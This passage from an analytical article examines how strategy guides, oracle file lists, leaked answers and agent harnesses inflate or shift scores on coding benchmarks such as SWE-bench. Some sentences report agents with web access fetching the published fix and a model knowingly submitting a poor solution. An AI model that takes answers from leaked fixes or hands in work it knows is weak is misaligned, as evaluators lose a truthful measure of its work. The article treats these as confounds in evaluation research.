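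Astra deserves credit for discovering the strategy, but its perfect scores are weak evidence that it had mastered fatigue. In September, Epoch AI banned the card to avoid measuring whether a model can find "one weird trick". This action filter makes the game harder and shifts the test from discovering an exceptional strategy towards carrying out an ordinary one. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so the ban probably didn't make the older scores unfair.

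The card also shows why the effect of a strategy guide can't be a fixed measure of how well a model uses advice. A clumsy player will gain only a little from a plan that requires careful play every turn, but could gain a great deal from one that avoids most of the danger. Epoch AI could test this by lifting the ban and explaining the trick to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 then achieved 20 objectives, it would have been capable of a near-perfect score all along but unable to discover the trick itself.

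## Coding agents: file locations, tests and tool design

The Earthborne Rangers guide contained an expert's plan for a whole game. A coding benchmark can reveal much of a task's solution by naming one file.

The best-known benchmark in this field is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks drawn from the history of 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts with a repository, which holds all the project's files as they stood before a particular repair, and an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. The model must produce a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. Evaluators apply the patch and run tests that the model hasn't seen. At least one of these tests fails on the original code and passes after the real repair. Others, typically about 50, check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

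The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average repair changes 33 lines. Suppose a user reports that adding one month to 31 January in a date library gives 3 March. The table shows how a benchmark or harness could take over each part of the repair.

| Part of the work | What the model does unaided | What the set-up could supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the place | Search the repository for the code that adds months | "Edit `offsets.py`" |
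| Understand the fault | Work out that the code creates a "31 February", which rolls over into March | "The result must not fall after the last day of the new month" |
| Write the fix | Cap the day, allowing for leap years | The name of the function that the tests will call, or the published repair |
| Check it | Write and run its own test | The hidden tests |

A harness-only baseline won't detect most of this help. A program that submits an empty patch scores zero even if the prompt identifies the exact lines to change, because an empty patch always fails at least one test. Measuring the help's effect requires removing it from the model's prompt.

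### Handing over the files

The models of 2023 couldn't read a whole repository, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to show them. They normally used BM25, a search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue and gives rare words more weight. For comparison, they gave the model the files that the real repair had changed, in what they called the "oracle" condition.

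| What Claude 2 received | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Files chosen by BM25 | 1.96% |
| The files that the real repair changed | 4.8% |
| Only the changed parts of those files, with 15 lines either side | 5.9% |

The list of files is privileged information rather than a derived fact, because it comes from the solution and can't always be worked out from the issue and the repository. A programmer could fix the date bug in the function that adds months or in the one that builds dates, but only one of these would be on the list. Jimenez and colleagues call the condition less realistic because an engineer may not know in advance which files need changing.

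Claude 2 solved more than twice as many tasks when given the right files, but it still failed 95% of tasks, so finding the files was not its main difficulty. Leaving out irrelevant code also accounted for part of the gain. When Jimenez and colleagues let BM25 retrieval fill a longer prompt, the share of tasks with all the right files included rose from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

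Modern harnesses usually let the model search the repository itself, but some benchmarks still compare oracle files with BM25 retrieval. *SWE-Opt* (2026), which tests whether models can make code faster, includes both.

### Remembering the files

A model can also skip the search if it learned about the project in training. Researchers found in 2025 that models can often name the faulty file from the issue without seeing the repository. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) also examines whether models have learned to do SWE-bench tasks or memorised them.

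A correct guess of the file's location isn't always evidence of memory, because the issue may contain it. *Agentless* (2024) reports that this is true of around half the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. A good test of memory would exclude those issues.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones. Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the earlier tasks and 4.2% of the later ones, and most other models also showed little difference. But the models were given the right files in this comparison (the oracle condition), so it couldn't test whether they remembered where to look. A project's layout also changes slowly, so a model could know it well enough to locate a bug reported after the model's training ended.

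A model that remembers where a project keeps its date code deserves credit for that knowledge, but its score is weaker evidence that it could find the right files in an unfamiliar project. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, therefore includes 276 tasks from startups' private repositories. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones.

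Memorisation can't account for all of the earlier model's 22-point drop. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 51.9% to 47.1%, and it is hard to see why one new version would make a model so much less dependent on memory. The two models also ran in different harnesses, and the private tasks may be harder.

### Requirements, interfaces and hidden tests

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, and the real repairs change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Short issues often leave out details that matter for changes of this size, so human writers rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Where relevant, they also added an interface naming the classes and functions that the tests expect.

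Giving the model the interface prevents unfair failures. If the hidden tests for the date library call `add_months` with a new option named `clip`, a model that fixed the bug correctly but named the option `cap` would fail. Supplying the name solves this problem, but it also reveals a design decision, which was to add an option instead of changing the result for every user.

The requirements describe behaviour and leave the implementation to the model, but they can still include cases the model would otherwise have to think of itself. For example, if the hidden tests cover leap years, a requirement might mention them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well models implement a repair after receiving significant details, not how well they resolve ambiguity. *SpecBench* (2026) criticises SWE-bench and its variants for assuming a "perfect specification", when working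 out what to build is an important part of the job.

This help is reasonable if the claim is that a model can implement a clear specification. Real engineers often get one, and when they don't, they can ask a colleague. To measure how well a model works without one, researchers could run it with and without the requirements, providing the interface both times. Without the interface, some correct patches would fail because their names didn't match those in the tests, and the requirements would look more valuable than they are. Deng and colleagues describe the setting without requirements as potentially interesting.

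A detailed specification can also mislead. Morph describes a user's report about one task whose specification requires a function to return an empty value, while the hidden test checks for the value "1". A model that follows the instructions fails, though it might have passed by ignoring them.

Access to the hidden tests would help a model far more than access to the requirements. It could submit a patch, read the error and try again until everything passed, without having to decide what the correct behaviour was. SWE-bench deliberately withholds these tests. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes some harnesses that have a language model write substitute tests from the issue, including one that also looks up a relevant existing test file as a guide. The model still has to work out the correct behaviour, so it deserves part of the credit for a good substitute test.

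Sometimes the answers themselves leak into a benchmark run. One submitter to SWE-bench Pro asked for their pending result to be withheld because it drew on public material that matched later versions of the code or its tests.

### Tools without answers

Most coding harnesses give the model tools but leave it to find the code that needs changing and work out the fix. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes an early harness with a file viewer, an editor, search commands and a system for managing what stays in the prompt. A search command greatly reduces how much the model has to read, but the model still has to decide what to search for and recognise the right result.

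Its smaller successor, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line, which is enough to search files, edit them and run programs. This makes it a good approximation to a bare-model baseline. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with specialised file tools, longer instructions and automatic summaries of long histories. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every request at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

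The extra material can apparently make a big difference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites this 9.5-point gap as evidence that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks. The lower score comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard and has a margin of error of 3.6 points. The higher one is less certain because Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported.

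Other results for the same model fall in between. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) compared three products on the 731 public tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* (Center for AI Safety) used a harness with only a command line.

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source of the score | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
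| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Command line only | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported | 55.4% |

Joobandi works for the company that sells Auggie, so Auggie's first place deserves some scepticism. The company had less reason to care how the other agents ranked, although it might have set up its own product more carefully. The company's score for Claude Code is 3.9 points above Scale's figure for SWE-agent, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent.

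The command-line result is the most informative because Opus 4.5 did about as well with the simplest tools as in three commercial products. Claude Code's tools therefore probably don't explain most of the 9.5-point difference. Scale's configuration may have lowered the model's score, or the self-reported run may have used more generous settings. "Claude Code" also refers to many versions, and two scores listed here under that name differ by nearly six points.

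Epoch AI reports even larger swings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Noise can account for part of these swings, because the gap between the best and worst of several harnesses grows with the number tested, even if they are equally good. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which repeated runs of one unchanged agent had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of four identical harnesses would differ by about three points on average, so most of an 11- or 15-point swing is probably due to the harness.

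### Changing the harness or running it again

Liu and Han measured this noise by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. They reported only offline runs, because agents with web access had often fetched the published fix.

On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and changing the harness also changed 13%. A task that passes in Claude Code and fails in OpenCode is therefore very weak evidence that Claude Code is better at that kind of task. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26% of tasks, but the seven models differ a lot in strength, so two closely matched models might disagree less often.

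No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 391 tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead of the others (uncertainty range roughly zero to four). Removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its command line and using a version from a year earlier each changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task out of 45. When a tool was removed, the model could presumably do the same work with another.

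The two large exceptions both involved OpenCode, which scored eight to nine points worse than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. This is probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this could be chance (p = 0.076).

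With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the larger set. The Qwen result would therefore be little help to a firm choosing a harness for DeepSeek.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on different tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. It normally uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. Triframe uses extra model calls to propose and rate several actions before carrying one out.

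METR found no significant advantage for the commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. When it resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples, so Triframe was probably no worse. Codex might do better with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for it.

The products are designed for a person who checks in on the work, which may explain why they didn't win. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user. Claude Code keeps a to-do list, and in one run Opus 4.5 worked through all four steps of its plan, found at the last step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

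### Forty times as many tokens?

Harnesses that solve the same number of tasks can differ widely in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and all but the largest gap could easily be due to chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness.

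| Harness, with Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Turns per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 18 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 26 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 22 |

The Goose figure is hard to believe. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks in about 18 turns each, so the average per turn is

(28,142 × 24) / (50 × 18) ≈ 750 tokens

A harness has to resend the instructions and relevant history at every turn, but 750 tokens is barely a page of text, and the same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000. Goose's reported total therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev say that accounting differences may be one cause, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust because it compares totals. That argument works only if both totals count the same things.

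OpenCode and OpenHands report their tokens the same way, and OpenCode used only 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with the other model, MiniMax M2.5. Other studies find gaps well short of 40-fold. Liu and Han report that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model and under 10% more with some others. In tests by imec, a Belgian research centre, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 of 64 tasks in Codex and 32 in Claude Code. According to Morph's summary, the computing cost was $22.80 in Codex and $45 in Claude Code.

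The three harnesses Vats and Golev tested also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences may matter to users even when the pass rates are equal, because a wrong solution that looks finished takes effort to catch. All three had nearly the same instructions, including the same advice on debugging and testing. The test therefore compares their tools and control loops more than their strategic advice, and it may understate how much the harnesses differ as shipped.

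### Stronger models and harder tasks

These results may conflict because newer models need less help from the harness. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, first compared entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 13.6 points higher in OpenHands. The stronger Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 points higher in OpenHands.

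OpenHands closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score for the older model and 16% for the newer one, so the change isn't only due to the newer model having less room to improve. These figures come from leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, so other settings may have differed.

Hu and colleagues then ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. If changing the harness alters 13% of outcomes here too, each lead has a standard error of about 2 points, and the drop could easily be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little, the middle ones more, and the strongest by only 0.6 points. A very weak model may be unable to use the extra tools.

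CAIS found a similar decline for OpenAI's models. Codex beat a command-line harness by 25% with GPT-5 and by 4% with the later GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, a harness can now add almost nothing, since Claude Opus 5 scores 97% in mini-SWE-agent (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning in all their runs, which could exaggerate the value of a complex harness. When Liu and Han switched it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. That test had only 45 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Written plans and specialised tools may partly replace the model's own reasoning.

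The pattern reverses on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, the model must rebuild a whole program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. Only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. GitTaskBench, where models use existing repositories to carry out varied tasks, showed a similar pattern.

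Hu and colleagues added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent to find out which parts of a harness helped. The table shows some of the effects on ProgramBench scores, in points.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Sub-agents for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortened history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The most helpful sub-agents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the result before submission. General sub-agents for jobs such as design and coding lowered the scores, so delegation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers had worked out a good method for ProgramBench and built it into the harness, which therefore provides strategic advice as well as a tool.

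The advice seems to have corrected the model's poor judgment of how much to investigate before writing code. When rebuilding a program called jq, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran 133 experiments on the original program and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran 43 and passed 68%. On another program, it ran three experiments in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 experiments and 75% with all the components. The model still wrote the code in both cases. Repairing a small bug requires less of this planning, which may be why the same kind of help adds little on SWE-bench.

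### When the context runs out

A harness matters most when a model can't fit the whole task in its prompt. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three sizes of context window, the most text the model can read at once. In the control condition, the harness kept the full history in the prompt and stopped when the history no longer fit. In the other condition, it shortened old tool results once the window was half full, but always kept the newest four intact. It also intervened when the model kept repeating itself.

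| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with the modified harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The model solved two thirds more tasks with the modified harness when the context window was smallest, but no more when it was largest, because almost no run filled the largest window. The harness also helped three other models with the smallest window, and Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

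Neither harness contained any answers, so the model deserves credit for every repair. The 29 extra solutions with the smallest window still depended on the harness, which let the model keep working after the control had stopped. The modified version used 4.6 hours of solving time, compared with 1.3 for the control. Lewis tested all the changes together, so the results don't separate the effect of shortening the history from that of the interventions.

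Hu and colleagues found that shortening the history lowered ProgramBench scores, which seems to contradict this. But their models had a much larger budget, 350,000 tokens before the strongest form of compression began. The shortened prompts may have lost details of the original program that the model needed later. Discarding old text is harmful when the model has room to keep it, but worthwhile if the model would otherwise have to stop.

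Longer tasks fill the context window sooner, but that doesn't always change the score. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks. The other two harnesses also failed most of those 11.

### Budgets and connections

Harnesses can differ in how long they let the model work. The footnotes to Scale Labs' leaderboard, which looks standardised, show that some models had 50 turns and others 250, and that some of the newer entries used mini-SWE-agent. The page also gives two scores for GPT-5, 23.3% in its description and 41.8% in its table. A larger budget may explain the gap, because Deng and colleagues capped spending at $2 per task for part of their analysis, but the reasoning settings may also have differed.

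METR worried that 8 million tokens were too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so it raised the limit to 32 million. The result barely changed, which suggests that 8 million were already enough.

The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can affect the score more than the harness's design does. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the first score would have blamed the harness, or perhaps the model, for a problem with the adapter.

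## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

Most coding comparisons keep one model and swap its harness. This shows how much the harness can change a score, but not how much of the score is due to the model. A four-arm comparison can divide the credit for a single score between the model and the harness. A crossed experiment, which runs every model in every harness, can show whether the model or the harness accounts for more of the differences between scores.

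### Splitting a single score

Write v(neither) for the score of a trivial chooser without the special harness, v(M) for the model alone, v(H) for the harness alone and v(MH) for the two together. The model's contribution depends on when we add it. If we add it first, it gains v(M) − v(neither). If we add it to a harness that is already there, it gains v(MH) − v(H). The second gain minus the first is the interaction:

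I = v(MH) − v(M) − v(H) + v(neither)

This is negative when the two do the same work and positive when each needs the other. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the two gains:

φ_M = ½[v(M) − v(neither)] + ½[v(MH) − v(H)]

φ_H = ½[v(H) − v(neither)] + ½[v(MH) − v(M)]

*AgentSHAP* (2025) uses the same method to divide credit among an agent's tools. It cites a proof that no other method has all four of these desirable properties: the shares add up to the total gain, equal contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, and shares can be added across tasks.

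PokerSkill, a set of expert rules that gives a model a short list of poker actions, is a good example because Li and colleagues measured three of the four scores. For the fourth, with neither model nor harness, we can use a player who folds every hand and so loses the blinds, an average of 750 mbb/hand.

| Model | v(M) | v(H) | v(MH) | Model's share | Rules' share | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
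| GPT-5.5 | −132 | −132 | −57 | 346.5 | 346.5 | −543 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −132 | −80 | 299 | 371 | −494 |

Adding GPT-5.5 first gains 618 mbb/hand and adding it to the rules gains 75, so its share is the average, 346.5 mbb/hand.

The size of the shares depends heavily on the baseline, even though GPT-5.5's results stay the same. Using the 646 that an always-folding player actually lost to GTO Wizard AI cuts GPT-5.5's share to 294.5. Using the 2,849 lost by a player choosing random legal actions raises it to 1,396.

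The difference between the shares doesn't have this problem. Both formulas contain −½v(neither) and +½v(MH), so these terms cancel:

φ_M − φ_H = v(M) − v(H)

The rules are therefore 72 ahead of Opus 4.6 whatever baseline we choose. Which of them gets more credit depends only on how they score playing alone, not on the joint score. The difference between their solo scores has a standard error of √(44² + 19²), or 48, so even the rules' lead is uncertain.

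### Equal shares can mean opposite things

GPT-5.5 and the rules each get half the credit, but very different situations could produce the same split. The second and third rows are invented.

| Situation | v(M) | v(H) | v(MH) | Each share | Interaction | Cost of removing the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They do the same work (GPT-5.5) | −132 | −132 | −57 | 346.5 | −543 | 75 |
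| They do separate work | −403.5 | −403.5 | −57 | 346.5 | 0 | 346.5 |
| Each is useless alone | −750 | −750 | −57 | 346.5 | +693 | 693 |

The four scores are more informative than the split, because a reader who saw only that the split assigns 346.5 to the rules would badly overestimate how much GPT-5.5 depends on them.

The split also depends on how many contributors we count. Suppose the rules came as two interchangeable copies, either of which was enough on its own. A three-way Shapley calculation would cut GPT-5.5's share from 346.5 to 256, even though the play would be identical. This matters for real harnesses because researchers can count a harness as one contributor or as a dozen overlapping parts.

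### Variance in a crossed experiment

Many harnesses have no meaningful score without a model. A file viewer and a command line can't repair a bug by themselves. Crossed experiments avoid this problem by comparing harnesses with each other.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a small experiment with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or history compression. The improved harness added compression and retries, and the full harness added self-checking and the ability to return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages averaged over two runs.

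| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

We can write each score as

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

where μ is the overall mean, α_m is how far model m's mean is from μ, and β_h is the same for harness h. The remainder, γ_mh, is the interaction. GLM-5.1 is 0.1 above the overall mean and the full harness is 5.1 above it, so we'd expect GLM-5.1 to score 63.2 in the full harness. It scored 65.5, which makes the interaction +2.3.

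Squaring these effects and summing them over all nine scores attributes 88% of the variance to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to their interaction. The 9% includes random variation between runs, and separating that from the interaction would take more repeats.

The paper summarises the same data as a ratio. The variance averages 18.48 when the harness changes around a fixed model and 2.37 when the model changes in a fixed harness, so the harness's variance is 7.8 times as large. But as *MedicalHarness* points out, both averages include the interaction between model and harness, which makes up about three quarters of the 2.37. Removing it from both raises the ratio to about 30.

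### The Binding Constraint Thesis

The paper uses this experiment to support its Binding Constraint Thesis, which is that on long tasks, and among leading models of comparable ability, the choice of harness often explains as much of the variance in scores as the choice of model, or more. The argument for the thesis comes from control theory. The harness controls what the model sees, when it receives information about an error, and whether it gets another try. A better model may make fewer errors, but it can't respond to an error that the harness never reports.

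The paper also cites large differences between published scores, including several from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 also scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose harness, and o4-mini nearly 48 points lower. These drops come from replacing a specialised coding harness with one that wasn't built for coding.

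The design of the three-by-three experiment made a large ratio likely. The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the variance between models low, and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They acknowledge that the ratio of 7.8 isn't universal, that the variance depends on the choice of harnesses, and that leaderboard scores are a poor way to pick comparable models because they depend on harnesses too.

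The harness effect in this experiment is far too large to be noise, but the interaction between model and harness may be noise. Liu and Han found that repeating a run changed 13% of outcomes on hard tasks from the same benchmark. With that much noise, three identical models would differ by about as much as these three did, and chance would produce most of the interaction. The paper on this experiment also reports that the ranking of two models reversed when the harness changed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most reversals possible with three harnesses, but identical models would average 4.5.

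### Different samples, different shares

In a much larger experiment, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and programming tasks, with one run per combination and partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the small Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, mainly because the model scored only 25.9 in Goose.

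Dividing the variance of their published scores in the same way gives very different answers depending on what we include:

| Included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten models, all seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen or Gemma, the weakest two | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without Nanobot, the weakest harness | 44% | 5% | 51% |

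Removing two weak models cuts the model's share from 51% to 31%, and then removing one weak harness cuts the harness's share from 28% to 5%. The claim that "the harness explains 28% of performance" therefore describes this set of models and harnesses, and may be wrong for another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about leaderboards. A benchmark that reliably ranked a wide range of older models may fail to separate the current leaders, so its reliability must be re-estimated as the models change.

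The tasks matter just as much. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran up to four models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, four times per task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, once per task. The next table divides the variance for two benchmarks from each study.

| Benchmark | Source | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
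| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with a long context) | Zhang and colleagues | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| VitaBench (multi-turn services) | Zhang and colleagues | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 33% | 30% | 37% |

Codex CLI accounted for most of the LOCA-Bench result. MiniMax M3 scored 87% in Codex CLI but between 13% and 24% in the other three harnesses, and every other model also scored highest on LOCA-Bench in Codex CLI. On a set of 45 coding tasks, however, MiniMax M3 scored 31% in Codex CLI and 63% in OpenCode.

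### Evidence against a strong version of the thesis

Some studies find that the harness hardly matters. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three models in two harnesses on problems from eight areas of science, with more than 25,000 runs. They used separate diagnostic questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each area. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the scope of the problem for 30.1% and the harness for 1.5%.

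This experiment has the opposite bias to the three-by-three one. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the harnesses, ReAct and an ordinary tool-calling loop, were very similar. Swapping one simple loop for another did little, but Ríos-García and colleagues go too far when they conclude that better harnesses can't fix the models' reasoning.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. Its statistical model has no interaction term, so it can't detect a harness that helps one model and hurts another.

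*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance across 60,112 pass-or-fail results on safety tests, but shifted DeepSeek's score on one test by 47.5 percentage points. The 0.5% is not directly comparable with the 88% above, which comes from average scores. Shares of variance based on individual results tend to be small because most of the variation is between questions.

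According to the paper that proposes the thesis, a crossed experiment on long tasks could falsify it if scores varied more between comparable models than between harnesses. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading models with similar average scores on TUA-Bench, on Terminal-Bench 4, which allows eight hours per task. By the thesis's own measure, changing the model produces an average variance of 90 and changing the harness 60. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of models with one run per task. In the scores from Yao and colleagues, the two variances are almost equal for the eight strongest models. Most of these results fit a modest version of the thesis, that the harness often matters about as much as the choice between similar models, but not the claim that it usually matters more.

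### Why some pairings work badly

Averages also hide the most useful finding for someone choosing a harness, which is that the best choice can depend on the model. On Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

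Claude leads by only five tasks out of 63 in OpenHands, which could easily be chance. But its lead changes by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, which is about six standard errors if we again assume that repeating a run changes 13% of outcomes. We can therefore be confident that PI suits GPT-6 Astra better than it suits Claude.

The logs show possible reasons for these differences. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra often avoids this by setting its own limit. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 kept sending edit commands without the new text. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way.

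In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. It ran a script in GIMP, an image editor, but left out the command to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for input. In PI, Kimi received no further output and the run ended at the 40-minute limit. In openJiuwen, the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what had gone wrong, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. The model deserves credit for the diagnosis, but it could make one only because the harness reported the timeout.

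Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Careful setup might partly explain this, because openJiuwen is a framework and the researchers had to assemble the coding agent themselves. Provider errors also cut short 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and the researchers counted these as failures.

Interactions between model and harness can cancel out when researchers average them over benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues calculated these interactions for the share of runs that ended normally with something to grade. In Codex CLI, the older Kimi K2.7's share was 17.6 points lower than expected on coding tasks and 14.4 points higher than expected on LOCA-Bench. Over all six benchmarks, the interaction was only +0.1.

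A run can end normally without the agent having done the work. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, every Kimi run in Codex CLI ended normally, but the average score was 12. In OpenCode, 88% of Kimi's runs ended normally, and the average score was 70. OpenCode still had the best overall results when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark, but the order of the other harnesses changed.

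Kapoor and colleagues found a similar split in web browsing, where Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. They also found that a harness supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included test examples in its prompt, and they dropped that harness from their analysis.

This may affect *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested three models in all four harnesses that come with τ-bench. The harness with worked examples tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5. Those tests used shopping tasks, while Kapoor and colleagues found the leak in airline tasks, so we don't know whether the same leak occurred. Each model also attempted only 15 tasks per harness. Changing the harness moved scores by up to 27 points, but the noise was about 13 points.

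### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

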